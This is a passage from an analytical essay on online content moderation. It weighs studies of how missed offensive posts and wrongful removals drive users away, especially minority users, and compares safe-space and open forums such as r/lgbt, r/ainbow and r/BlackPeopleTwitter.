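The survey experiment comes closer, because it compared men with women, and people from ethnic or sexual minorities, who made up 46% of the sample, with everyone else. The effect of toxic posts did not differ significantly in either comparison. But a difference in clicking between two halves of the sample had to be about 6 percentage points to be significant, which is as large as the average effect. The minority group also combined people with very different reasons to be offended. For example, a white gay man and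 a Black woman both counted as minority readers of a post expressing hatred of Black people.

In the mental-health experiment, the researchers found no clear differences in symptoms when they split the results by sex and ethnicity. They also examined a "minority composite", which appears to include everyone except white men, or about 70% of the sample. Loneliness rose somewhat more in that group, the opposite of what one would expect if the filter had made minority users feel more welcome. But the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and it was one of 56 comparisons in the same table, so several like it would be expected by chance.

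A sample of 664 is too small to reliably show whether the effect differs between groups. Between two equal halves, a difference in the effect on symptoms would need to exceed about 0.2 standard deviations to be significant. Between a group that makes up a tenth of the sample and everyone else, it would need to exceed about 0.33, more than twice the average effect. Gay participants could have benefited from the filter while everyone else got worse, and this experiment could easily have failed to detect the difference.

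Both extension experiments also recruited only people who were still using social media, a bias that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Anyone who had left Twitter because of insults by 2022 never saw the ad, and the accounts in the Twitter study were older than average. People who stay on a platform for years probably tolerate its insults better than those who leave. The experiments may therefore underestimate how many people a platform would lose by missing offence, particularly in the communities with the most reason to leave.

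### Insults to Wikipedia's editors

Comments on a Wikipedia editor's user talk page are addressed to that editor, whereas most toxic comments in a feed are about somebody else. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023), Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier collected all 57 million comments on the talk pages of 8.5 million editors, over 20 years and in six languages. They counted a comment as toxic if Perspective scored it at least 0.8 for any of six kinds of offence.

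The researchers could not assign insults at random, so they compared editors who had received a toxic comment with similarly active editors who had received an ordinary one. For each group, they counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before and the 100 days after the comment. Suppose insulted editors went from 20 active days to 17, and the comparison group from 20 to 18. The insulted editors lost three days and the others two, so the estimated loss from the insult is one day.

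The actual loss was 1.2 days in the English edition. Smirnov and colleagues give the range across languages as 0.5 to 2 days per person, though their estimate for Italian is 0.3. These losses are averages. Some editors carried on as usual, some took a break and some never came back.

New editors were especially likely to leave. Those who received a toxic comment on one of their first two contributions were 1.8 times less likely to continue than other newcomers. In the English edition, about 53 of every 100 people who make one edit make another. If that is the normal rate, about 29 in 100 would continue after a toxic comment, so 24 more would leave. Experienced editors were also more likely to leave after a toxic comment, but they rarely leave otherwise. Only 0.7% of those who reach 100 contributions stop there.

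The insults may not have caused all of this loss. Smirnov and colleagues matched editors on how active they were, but not on what they had been doing. People often write hostile comments in response to an edit they dislike, and a newcomer whose edits other people reject may leave because of the rejection. Some newcomers are vandals, who attract insults and may then stop editing because administrators block them. Both patterns would make insults look more harmful than they are. Classifier errors probably have the opposite effect, since mixing up toxic and ordinary comments in simulations generally made the estimated loss too small.

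Editors' accounts suggest that at least part of the effect is real. Smirnov and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians in which 20% of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5% said they had stopped altogether. The respondents volunteered for the survey, so these figures may not apply to editors in general, and people who had left for good were presumably hard to reach.

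Even if heavily discounted, the estimated effect of an insult on its target would be large compared with any plausible effect on bystanders. If insults caused only a tenth of the extra departures among newcomers, each insult would still raise the target's chance of leaving by 2.4 percentage points. That is 120 times the 0.02 percentage points assumed for someone who only reads an offensive comment.

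The data don't include editors' gender, ethnicity or sexuality, so we can't tell from them whether the same insult is more likely to drive out a minority editor. Smirnov and colleagues found ethnic slurs in many of the toxic comments, and they cite surveys in which women who experienced toxicity were more likely than men to stop contributing. The surveys make a difference between groups plausible, but nobody has tested for one using the editing records.

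### Reporting hateful posts on Twitter

A randomized experiment on Twitter by Rafael Jiménez-Durán, who also worked on the 2022 extension experiment, focused on the targets of hate speech. In ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022), he argued that because platforms earn money from engagement, moderation should be profitable when it raises engagement among the people hate speech attacks or offends by more than it lowers everyone else's.

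*Content Moderation and Online Behavior* (Jimenez Duran, 2021) sets out the registered plan, which was to collect a daily sample of Twitter users who had posted hate speech and report a random half of them under the platform's rules against hateful conduct. Reporting a post made Twitter more likely to remove it. *The economics of content moderation*, a working paper by Jiménez-Durán, found that the people whom the posts attacked became more active on Twitter, while the users who had posted the hate speech were just as active as before and just as likely to post hate again.

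Jiménez-Durán's experiment is the best evidence here that missed offence discourages its targets. Because he chose at random which half of the users to report, the two halves should have been alike in every other respect, including how heated their arguments were, and the objections to the Wikipedia study don't apply. But he randomised reports rather than removals, so if Twitter also locked some authors' accounts or took other measures after a report, those could have encouraged the targets too. The targets' greater activity also doesn't show that they were less likely to leave.

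In a second experiment, he changed people's beliefs about how much content Twitter removes, but this did not change how much money they wanted for taking a break from social media. Knowing in general that a platform moderates may matter less to people than what happens to a post about them.

### Posting the rules

New members who have never received an insult may still stay silent because they expect one. J. Nathan Matias tested whether posting the rules, which takes very little effort, would help in r/science, a Reddit discussion community with 13.5 million subscribers. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* describes the study, which he conducted with the community. It covered 2,190 discussions in August and September 2016.

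Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* describes an experiment in which a short message appeared at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The message welcomed readers, listed the kinds of comment that moderators would remove, and mentioned that there were 1,200 moderators. Without it, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of writing something that the moderators allowed to stay. The message raised this chance to about 61%, and more newcomers took part.

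The message threatened people with removal, but its visible promise of strict moderation seems to have encouraged some newcomers more than it deterred them. They may have expected less abuse, or just been glad to know what the moderators wanted. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the message banned jokes, memes and medical advice along with abuse. It also didn't vary how many offensive comments people saw. Still, the result suggests that a platform can sometimes reduce both kinds of loss without moving its threshold, because people who know the rules write fewer comments that moderators have to remove, and new people join in.

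Matias did not compare minority newcomers with others. He posted the rules of an existing community with one fairly clear norm, so the effect might be weaker on a platform whose members disagree about what is abusive.

### Why readers and targets seem to react differently

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it harder to say why their results differ.

| Study | Whose behaviour | What differed between groups | Comparison | Result |
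| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, engagement | Readers | About 19 toxic items hidden per day | Random | Less time and less reading |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, mental health | Readers | Nearly all toxic items hidden | Random | More anxiety and depression |
| Grüning and Katsaros, second trial | Readers | About a quarter of one item hidden in 60 days | Random | No clear change |
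| Smirnov and colleagues | Targets | One toxic comment received | Matched | Fewer active days, more exits |
| Jiménez-Durán | Targets | Hateful post reported | Random | More activity |
| Matias | Newcomers | Rules posted | Random | More newcomers took part |

The lack of random assignment on Wikipedia can't fully explain why abuse appears to discourage its targets there, because the randomised Twitter experiment also found that effect. But the lack of random assignment may well explain why the Wikipedia effects are so large.

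The difference in duration between the studies probably matters less than it first appears. The Wikipedia records cover 20 years, but Smirnov and colleagues measured lost activity over 100 days, not much longer than the six weeks of the extension experiments. Those experiments were too short to detect people who put up with insults for a year and then leave.

The difference between reading and posting may explain more. Much of the engagement that fell in the 2022 experiment was reading and scrolling, which toxic arguments can encourage because people are curious. Wikipedia editors work in public, where others can attack them for what they write. Still, when the extension hid toxic text, its users' reactions and posts in the browser showed no clear overall change, and they posted less on Twitter from their phones.

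The distinction between bystander and target seems the most important. It fits all of the results, and it makes sense that someone might find a stranger's quarrel interesting but leave after being insulted themselves. But when an insult is aimed at a group, a reader can be both bystander and target. A gay reader who comes across a joke about gay people that wasn't addressed to him is one example. None of these studies measured how such readers react, though they are the readers who matter most for the rule Binns and colleagues proposed.

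The threshold formula can at least take direct targets into account. Let *t* be the chance that the person under attack leaves because of a missed offence. Adding this to the expected exits among other readers gives a threshold of

*r* / (*r* + *t* + *n* × *e*)

With the earlier values of 0.01 for *r* and for *n* × *e*, the threshold was 0.5. If *t* is 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.25. Even if bystanders never left, it would be only 0.33. A platform could therefore reasonably use a lower threshold for replies that address a minority member than for remarks about a film or a football team, where *t* is zero. To set that lower threshold, the platform would have to measure *t* among its own minority members.

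## Removal records and surveys: what having comments removed does

Authors whose comments are removed may be angrier than other users or newer to the site, and some would have left anyway, so comparing them with everyone else doesn't show how many left because of the removal. The best studies compare authors who wrote similar comments but differed, partly by luck, in whether or when those comments were removed. Most of the removals in these studies were probably rightful, so the studies give only indirect evidence about people who lose acceptable comments.

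### Comments on either side of Facebook's threshold

In the summer of 2022, Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold on a classifier for violence and incitement, so that readers saw them only if they chose to view all comments. It deleted comments above a second, higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses these thresholds as a natural experiment. A comment just above the deletion threshold is much like one just below it, but Facebook is far more likely to delete it. If people who wrote comments just above the threshold then behave differently, on average, from people who wrote comments just below it, deletion is the likely reason.

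The threshold wasn't strict. Facebook deleted some lower-scoring comments after users reported them, and other systems left some higher-scoring ones up. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the increase in the chance of deletion. For example, if users just above the threshold posted two fewer comments on average than those just below it, and their chance of deletion was 40 percentage points higher, the estimated effect of each deletion would be five fewer comments.

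The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million adults in the United States. This table shows the estimated effect of a deletion on authors with no recent violations, with 95% confidence intervals for the first column of results.

| Days after the comment | Change in posts and comments | Change in later comments that Facebook hid or deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 |
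| 14 | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) | −0.14 |
| 21 | −4.0 (−9.4 to 1.5) | −0.20 |
| 28 | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 |

People whose comments fell just below the threshold posted about 13 times in the first week, so a deletion cut activity that week by about a third. Deletion also cut the number of later comments that Facebook acted on by about half. Part of that drop came from people posting less, but the share of their comments that Facebook acted on also fell by roughly a quarter.

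Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules, but after a while stopped deterring them from commenting. The claim about rule-breaking is well supported, and the claim about commenting is partly right. The counts are cumulative, so if people had kept posting 4.6 fewer comments each week, the 28-day figure would be about −18, well outside the interval. Activity must therefore have recovered at least partly, assuming that the smaller group followed for 28 days was similar to the others.

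That result is still compatible with many authors quitting. At 13 comments a week, an author would write about 52 in four weeks. If 5% of authors had quit for good straight after the deletion and everyone else had carried on as before, the average would have fallen by only 2.6 comments, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this study. Even a 19% exit rate would fit inside the interval. The exit rate of 0.01 used earlier to illustrate the threshold formula would be far too small to detect here.

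Deletion also affected other people in the same conversation. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, deleting one led to about 13 fewer later comments, seven of them by people other than its author, compared with about 28 later comments in similar threads just below the threshold. Some of the missing comments must have been part of quarrels that never developed, since Facebook also had fewer later comments to hide or delete, but others may have been good conversation. Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on its author or the thread.

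The measure of rule-breaking is flawed where removals are wrongful, because Facebook's own systems decided which later comments counted as violations. Suppose a classifier wrongly deletes a gay user's joke containing a reclaimed slur, and he stops making such jokes. He will then lose fewer comments, and a study of this kind will record better behaviour, although he has learned from the removal to avoid speech that his community considers acceptable.

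The design has a big advantage for anyone choosing a threshold because it measures effects on comments near the threshold, which are the ones a small change would affect. These comments probably include more wrongful removals than comments with very high scores. The published estimates combine the effects of wrongful and rightful removals, which the researchers could have estimated separately if somebody had labelled the comments. The estimates also compare deleting a comment with hiding it instead of with leaving it alone, so they may be too small.

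### Before and after a removal on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its volunteer moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) made use of the delay before many of these removals. About 40% came more than two hours after the comment was posted, and some users kept commenting in the meantime.

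Suppose the moderators remove Anna's comment after three hours and Ben's after four. At three hours, both have broken a rule, but only Anna has had her comment removed. If her comments improve more than Ben's at that point, the removal probably caused the difference, because an argument that was cooling down should have affected both.

Using several hundred such pairs, the researchers found that a removal made the user's next comment less likely to break the rules. They found no clear effect on swearing or on how persuasive the comments were. They compared only one comment before the removal with one after it, so the result covers only the very short term.

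It also covers only people who came back. Members who had lost a comment left the community at somewhat higher rates than other members, even when the researchers accounted for how active they had been. The threshold formula requires data on this kind of exit, but this comparison is much weaker than the one between Anna and Ben, because a bad argument could lead someone both to break a rule and to give up on the forum, even if no comment was removed.

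Srinivasan and colleagues assumed that moderators never removed an acceptable comment, so their study doesn't measure the effect of wrongful removals separately. ChangeMyView's moderators usually explained a removal and told the author how to appeal, which may have reduced its effect. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) cites 2019 research suggesting that people are more likely to post again if they think a removal was fair. Wrongful removals may therefore drive away more people than the mostly rightful removals on ChangeMyView did. But the difference could be small, because people whose comments broke the rules often feel unfairly treated too.

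### Who removes a post, and in what words

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Reddit study, examined how moderators notify users of removals. It covered 11.8 million removal messages sent to 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025. The messages came from bots, moderators' personal accounts, or accounts shared by a whole moderation team. The researchers scored each user from 0 to 1 on "self-censorship", meaning an unusually large drop in posting, and on "resistance", meaning an unusually high rate of further removals.

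Users scored lowest on self-censorship after a message from a bot. Average scores were 0.072 higher after a message from a personal account and 0.085 higher after one from a team account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally, and that an anonymous team makes an appeal seem hopeless.

Another possible explanation is that bots and people remove different things. About half of the messages concerned accounts that were unverified, too new or too low in karma (Reddit's points for well-received posts), and bots sent nearly all of those. Only 0.5% of bots' messages were about harmful or illegal content, compared with 3.8% of those from personal accounts and 7.0% of those from team accounts. The difference between bots and people persisted within each category of violation, so the mix of violations can't explain all of it. But cases weren't assigned at random,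 so human moderators may still get the harder ones within a category.

The average self-censorship score was 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content and 0.081 after removals for formatting mistakes. Under the published formula, a user who posts exactly as much as before scores 0.065. If everyone in a category had reacted the same way, the two averages would correspond to falls in posting of about 46% and 15%. The scores are not the percentage of users who went quiet. The formula uses the logarithm of later posts divided by earlier ones, which is undefined for a user who never posts again.

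Longer explanations were associated with more resistance, and a warm tone with less. Addressing the user directly and positively was associated with less self-censorship but more resistance. Moderators may have written longer explanations to users who were already causing the most trouble, so long messages might predict further violations without causing them.

Only about 1% of the messages concerned harmful or illegal content, so this study is mainly about routine forum moderation. A newcomer who loses a post for having too little karma may well give up on Reddit, but not because they disagree with the moderators about what is offensive.

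### Good-faith newcomers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's records bear more directly on wrongful removal. In 2007 the number of active editors on the English edition stopped growing and began to fall. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) argues that the site's defences against vandalism contributed to the decline by also driving away well-meaning beginners.

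Those defences included bots that undo obvious vandalism within seconds, and semi-automated tools such as Huggle, which shows an editor suspicious changes one at a time and lets them undo each with a click. To find out whom these tools affected, the researchers sampled newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Coders read each newcomer's first edits without seeing the dates, and separated newcomers who were at least trying to help from vandals and jokers.

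Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. By 2010, tools accounted for 40% of the well-meaning newcomers whose edits were undone.

Newcomers who had an edit undone had 39% lower odds of staying, after accounting for the year, how much they had edited and a few other factors. Applied to the 2006 retention rate, that would lower it from 25.6% to about 17%. If the editor who undid the edit had used a tool, estimated retention drops to about 2%, though the estimate is so imprecise that anything from almost zero to 17% is plausible.

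These numbers don't explain much of the decline, however. An extra 12% of well-meaning newcomers had edits undone, and each of them became perhaps 8 percentage points less likely to stay, which lowers overall retention by about one point. Even if tools had undone all of the extra edits, the loss would be about three points, out of a fall of 14. Halfaker and colleagues also found that deleting a newcomer's work was associated with even lower retention, which would add to the loss, but retention also fell over the years among newcomers whose work survived. Rejection probably did drive people away, but it seems unlikely to have been the main direct cause of the decline.

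The tools may have done harm partly because their users rarely replied to newcomers. When a newcomer tried to discuss a rejected edit on the article's talk page, Huggle users replied 7% of the time. Editors who undid changes by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. A website could use a similarly quick tool and still reply to people, for instance by having a person answer appeals.

Insults seem to do even more damage than rejections on the same site. Smirnov and colleagues estimated that newcomers were 1.8 times less likely to continue after a toxic comment, which works out as roughly 63% lower odds, compared with 39% after an edit was undone by hand. But Smirnov and colleagues measured whether a newcomer made another edit at all, while Halfaker and colleagues measured whether they were still editing months later. People are also often rude about an edit they have just undone, so each estimate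 probably includes some of the other's effect.

An encyclopedia edit is also an imperfect stand-in for a comment, because other editors judge it on accuracy, sourcing and neutrality, and hardly ever on whether it offends anyone. Losing an hour's research may hurt more than losing a one-line joke. But an editor who is told that a sentence needs a source knows how to fix it, while someone whose comment a site calls hateful may feel personally rejected. Some of these rejections were right by Wikipedia's standards, since the group the coders classed as well-meaning included people whose edits were not useful. The records also don't identify minority editors.

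### What transgender, Black and conservative users lost

Researchers without access to a platform's records have to ask users to find out who has content removed. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 people in the United States whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The researchers deliberately recruited many transgender people, members of ethnic minorities and conservatives, so the overall rates don't describe the general public.

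Among transgender participants, 46% had lost content and 19% an account, compared with 26% and 10% of cisgender participants. Conservatives also reported more removals, with 34% losing content and 21% an account, compared with 25% and 10% of moderates. Black participants lost accounts more often than white participants (16% against 10%), but the difference in content removals was not significant.

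People in these three groups answered a second survey about what they had lost. The groups overlap slightly, and each percentage is a share of participants.

| What the site removed | Conservative (70) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly false information | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Hate speech | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Content removed as "adult" although it followed the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
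| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| Content about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

Haimson and colleagues conclude that sites mostly removed conservatives' posts for good reason, while transgender and Black participants mostly lost posts that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. One transgender participant came out on Facebook and found the post gone within an hour. One conservative had written that he hated LGBT people, and insisted that this was the truth and not hate speech.

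The survey asked only about removals that participants disagreed with, so every one was wrongful by their own norms. The researchers instead judged the removals by the sites' rules, working from short descriptions without seeing the posts. For many posts the choice of norm makes no difference, but for some it changes the verdict. Two participants said that Facebook had removed the sentence "Men are trash", which one of them had written about being sexually assaulted. Some readers would call the sentence an attack on half of humanity, others a fair complaint about people with more power. The researchers, who state that they are all politically liberal, put such posts in the grey area.

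Three of the 207 participants mentioned losing a post over a slur they had used about themselves, far fewer than complained about misuse of the "adult" label.

Self-reports can't establish an error rate. The survey didn't count posts, and somebody who posts ten times as often as someone else will lose more posts even if the site treats them identically. Most participants also had to guess who or what had removed their content, so the figures don't separate removals by classifiers from those by human moderators or those prompted by other users' reports. Participants may have misremembered some removals.

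The problem gets worse when a platform quietly shows a post to fewer people. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 TikTok users in Britain and found that marginalised users often felt censored for content within the rules. The questionnaire gave a video with very few views as an example of possible suppression because users treat low views as evidence of it, but an author can't tell from low views whether a video was suppressed or just unpopular.

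### Leaving, staying and holding back

After Facebook removed a post about white supremacy and racism, one Black participant in the survey by Haimson and colleagues concluded that the platform was not safe for women and Black people, and wrote, "I found a safer platform." It is unclear from this account whether the participant gave up Facebook entirely.

Another case involved both errors. A transgender participant swore at someone they considered transphobic. Twitter removed the reply and briefly suspended the participant, who complained that the site took no action against the other person. The removal was upsetting largely because Twitter had left the other person's comments up, so if the participant had quit the site, it would be hard to say whether censorship or missed offence was the primary reason.

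Some people change what they post instead of leaving. In *Dialing it Back*, Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used diaries and interviews to study shadowbanning, where a platform makes posts harder to find without removing them. They followed eight creators, including women, pole dancers, plus-size people and LGBTQIA+ people. The creators put a lot of unpaid work into avoiding shadowbans. They guessed at how the algorithm worked, often wrongly, and traded advice with one another. This work did not give them a secure income.

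Register, Grasso and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Initial Removal*, worked with Instagram creators for over a year and published five detailed accounts of what moderation had done to them. Both studies chose people because moderation had affected them, so the findings can show how moderation changes someone's posting but not how often it does.

They do suggest a reason not to judge wrongful removals by exits alone, because creators who earn their living on Instagram can't easily leave. A platform that set a strict threshold because very few of them left could end up with blander posts from frustrated creators who stayed. Counting lost posts on particular subjects, as well as lost members, would reveal some of this effect.

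### Tumblr's ban on adult content

Tumblr, a blogging site that had been popular with transgender and queer people, banned most adult content in December 2018 and used automated tools to find it. Exceptions included artistic nudity and photographs of gender-affirming surgery.

The tools often misjudged these exceptions, and sometimes much simpler cases. In the survey by Haimson and colleagues, one participant lost a selfie with tape covering their chest, which they said the rules allowed. Another had a post about being gay removed as "adult content". A third lost a post with images of art that included non-sexual nudity, and suspected that Tumblr's bots had made a mistake. The survey took place in autumn 2020 and asked about the past year, so users were still reporting mistakes well over a year after the ban began. Only 18 participants had lost anything on Tumblr, far too few to estimate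 an error rate. They had also used the site recently, so their answers don't show why others had already left.

Visits to Tumblr fell in the months after the ban, and transgender and queer users were among those who described leaving. In 2022, Tumblr settled with New York City's human rights commission over complaints that its enforcement had discriminated against LGBTQ users. The settlement indicates that the city took the complaints seriously, but it doesn't show how many users had posts wrongly removed or how many left as a result.

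It is tempting to treat the lost traffic as the price of a bad classifier, but a perfect classifier would have lost many of the same people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 users left:

- 700 had come for adult content that the new rule banned.
- 200 followed friends who had left.
- 100 left because Tumblr flagged posts that the rule still allowed.

Fixing the classifier would have kept the last 100 and perhaps some of the 200. If the first and last numbers were swapped, fixing it would have kept most of the people who left, but the traffic figures would look the same in both cases.

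After Reddit banned many communities at once in 2020, 15.6% of the roughly 17,000 users studied in *The Great Ban* (2024) left the site. Some would have left anyway, and many had been among the most toxic users, so this isn't an estimate for Tumblr. But these users had lost a whole community because of a deliberate decision, which illustrates how many people can leave over a rule even when no comment is misjudged.

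Whether a removal on Tumblr counts as an error also depends on the norm used to judge it. To someone who saw nude photographs as part of documenting a gender transition, the ban itself required wrongful removals, and a more accurate classifier would have made more of them. Raising the classifier's threshold for removal could have spared some of these photographs, but only by enforcing the ban less. This user needed a different rule, or a part of the site with its own rules.

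Tumblr could have measured the effect of its classifier's mistakes with the method from the Facebook study. Among posts that the ban allowed, it could have compared authors whose posts scored just above the threshold with authors whose posts scored just below it. Both groups were subject to the same ban, so any difference in how many left would have come from the flagging. To measure the effect of the ban itself, Tumblr would have had to introduce it at different times for different groups of users.

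### Exit after a wrongful removal

None of these studies measured the exit rate after a wrongful removal, which is *r* in the threshold formula. The closest evidence is from the Wikipedia records, which suggest that a rejection might make a well-meaning beginner about 8 percentage points less likely to stay. But beginners leave easily, and some of the rejected edits were poor. The Facebook results are consistent with any exit rate from zero to nearly one in five. A platform that had to choose between an *r* of 0.01 and 0.05 would be guessing. With the other numbers from the first row of the earlier table, the threshold is 0.5 at the lower rate and 0.83 at the higher.

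The evidence is weaker still for minority communities. The Facebook and ChangeMyView studies, which can separate the effect of a removal from the commenter's mood, don't report results by race, gender or sexuality. The surveys and interviews recorded identity but had no comparable group whose posts had stayed up. The experiment on suppressed posts about racism measured what Black bystanders thought of the community, not whether authors left.

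Only a very large platform could fill this gap. By the earlier calculation, distinguishing an exit rate of 0.01 from one of 0.02 takes about 2,300 authors in each group. If 10% of the authors near a deletion threshold belonged to the minority community, and 20% of their comments there were acceptable by its norm, only one author in 50 would be useful. The study would then need about 115,000 authors on each side of the threshold. Facebook's study had about 162,000 first-time offenders across both sides, from three months of data. A company of that size could collect enough authors within a year, but it would also have to find out who belonged to the community and ask its members to judge the comments. A news site could not do this with its own comment section and would have to rely on appeals, exit surveys and conversations with the people it was losing.

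## Case studies: safe spaces and open forums compared

If a platform loses some members because it removes too much and others because it removes too little, it can let people with different norms of offence talk in different places, under different rules. Some of those places will be safe spaces.

The moderators of an online safe space choose one norm and enforce it, knowing that outsiders will see many of their removals as wrongful. They may also control who can post, which a threshold for removing posts cannot do. Safe spaces go back to radical feminist groups of the 1970s, whose members wanted to speak freely among themselves as well as be protected from hostility.

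Reddit's communities, which volunteer moderators run under their own rules, include several kinds:

- Some are closed to outsiders, who can't even read them. r/blackfellas, a community for Black people, was private when Smith, Klassen and colleagues (2024) mentioned it in *Governance of the Black Experience on Reddit*.
- Some let anyone post but moderate strictly. The LGBT forum r/lgbt works this way.
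- r/BlackPeopleTwitter is open to everyone most of the time, but only certain members can comment in some of its discussions.

### Two LGBT forums on Reddit

r/lgbt calls itself a safe space. Its rules forbid telling other people that they should reclaim a slur, laugh at jokes about themselves or be less sensitive. A similar forum, r/ainbow, calls itself a free speech zone. Its moderators rarely remove comments and expect members to vote offensive ones down instead. When Anna Gibson studied the two forums, each one's description recommended the other to people who wanted a different style of moderation.

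Gibson's comparison, published in 2019, covered 275,406 comments from June 2016 to July 2017, after she had excluded posts by bots.

| | r/lgbt (safe space) | r/ainbow (free speech) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments | 183,093 | 92,313 |
| Moderators removed | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| Authors deleted | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Subscribers who commented in an average month | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Moderators in the safe space removed comments at more than four times the rate of those in the open forum. Some of that gap may be because r/lgbt attracted more abuse, since it had over three times as many subscribers.

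Gibson thought that the higher rate of self-deletion in r/lgbt might indicate more self-censorship. The difference is statistically significant but is only about two comments in a thousand, or about six in a thousand if we exclude comments that moderators removed, which users had less chance to delete. Deletion rates also don't include comments that people decided not to write. The difference in participation was not significant, so there is no clear sign that strict moderation either silenced or encouraged r/lgbt's subscribers, although an average could hide both effects.

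She also used a program that counts words by category to compare comments by people who posted ten times or fewer. On average, words expressing anger made up 1.06% of a comment in r/lgbt and 1.30% in r/ainbow. Positive words made up 4.25% in r/lgbt and 3.64% in r/ainbow. Gibson had argued in *Safe Spaces & Free Speech* (2017) that such policies establish how people should treat one another as well as setting a level of censorship.

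The two forums might attract different people, so Gibson repeated the comparison using only comments by people who had posted in both forums in the same month. The gap in positive words shrank from 0.61 to 0.22 percentage points, which suggests that much of it came from differences in who was posting. The gap in angry words barely changed, at 0.22 points.

The lower rate of angry words in r/lgbt could be due to people holding back their anger or to the removal of angry comments. Gibson couldn't analyse the text of removed comments, so her word counts left out any anger in them. The removals alone would account for the gap if about four in every hundred words in the removed comments expressed anger, which is one word in a 25-word comment.

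The existence of both forums shows that LGBT people on Reddit disagreed about which comments to tolerate. Two forums can keep both sides of a divided minority, whereas no single policy could keep both the blunt and the mild users in the earlier example. But 37% of the people who commented in r/ainbow also commented in r/lgbt. Many of them may have wanted strict moderation for some conversations and not for others.

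Gibson found very few pairs like this one. Most free speech offshoots on Reddit were tiny by comparison and centred on reactionary politics, so their members differed from the original community in much more than their preferences about moderation. Some LGBTQ+ people also use platforms that advertise free speech, and Brody et al. (2024) note that researchers have paid less attention to their experiences there.

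### Restricted threads on r/BlackPeopleTwitter

r/BlackPeopleTwitter collects screenshots of funny or insightful social media posts by Black people. It had 5.9 million members in August 2024, many of them not Black. Its rules ban racism, and they also ban complaints about slang or African American Vernacular English, a dialect that Twitter's hate speech classifiers were more likely to flag, according to research that Smith and colleagues cite.

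In April 2019 the moderators shut out everyone who wasn't Black, as an April Fool's joke that also expressed their weariness with white users' opinions. After a backlash they lifted the ban within three days, as The Daily Beast reported, but kept a narrower version. Moderators used to close the comments on heated political threads, but now they switch those threads to "Country Club" mode, in which anyone can read but only verified members can comment. According to Pulse Uganda, the name alludes to the clubs that kept Black Americans out.

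To get verified, a member photographs their forearm beside a piece of paper showing their username, the date and the time, and sends moderators a link to the picture. Moderators verify Black people, other people of colour and white "allies", but only Black members get a check mark beside their names. In 2019, white applicants had to write about what white privilege meant to them, according to Moguldom.

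This rule screens authors instead of comments. Suppose 600 unverified people want to comment on a heated thread, and 5% of them would write something abusive. Restricting the thread prevents 30 abusive comments and 570 acceptable ones. Nobody writes those 570 comments, so they never appear in a count of wrongful removals. The rule is a very blunt filter compared with leaving the thread open, but moderators used to close heated threads to everyone, and the rule lets verified members keep talking.

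The check mark also often lets readers of r/BlackPeopleTwitter know whether an author is Black, which is information that text classifiers lack. In Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs, Black annotators were much more tolerant of a slur when they imagined a Black author.

However, a photograph of a forearm is a poor way to check identity because it favours people with darker skin. A Black person with light skin may have trouble passing the test. Smith and colleagues relate it to the "brown paper bag test", in which the hosts of some social events charged guests whose skin was darker than a paper bag and let lighter-skinned guests in free. In 2019 one critic, whose mother was 1% Ghanaian, asked whether being half a percent Ghanaian would count.

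Smith and colleagues worked with the moderators to survey the forum in December 2021 and got 250 valid responses. Of the respondents who gave their race, about 39% were Black and 41% white. The survey didn't ask about restricted threads, but 66 people mentioned them or the moderators' habit of making the whole forum private after major news events. Of these, 40 were in favour and 26 against.

Black respondents split 20 to 13, much like white respondents, who split 15 to 8. One Black supporter compared the moderators to resident assistants in a dorm at a historically Black college, who are firm about the rules but won't report you for drinking. A Black opponent wrote, "It doesn't feel like community, it feels like segregation." Another had never applied because there were "too many things to go through" under a rule meant to protect Black members.

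Smith and colleagues infer from the numbers that support probably exceeds opposition. That seems plausible for the forum as a whole, but only 33 Black respondents expressed support or opposition, so the true share of support among Black members with an opinion could be anywhere from about 44% to 77%. Two thirds of the Black respondents didn't mention the subject.

### Blacksky

Bluesky is a social network similar to the old Twitter. It runs on a public standard, the AT Protocol, which lets independent groups run their own apps and servers on the same network, much as Gmail users can write to people on other email services. Rudy Fraser launched Blacksky on this network in May 2023, after Black users had complained about Bluesky's moderation (Sheffield, 2025, *User ban controversy reveals Bluesky's decentralized aspiration isn't reality*). Also in 2023, many users stopped posting in protest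 when they found that Bluesky accepted usernames containing racial slurs. Bluesky apologised and changed the policy.

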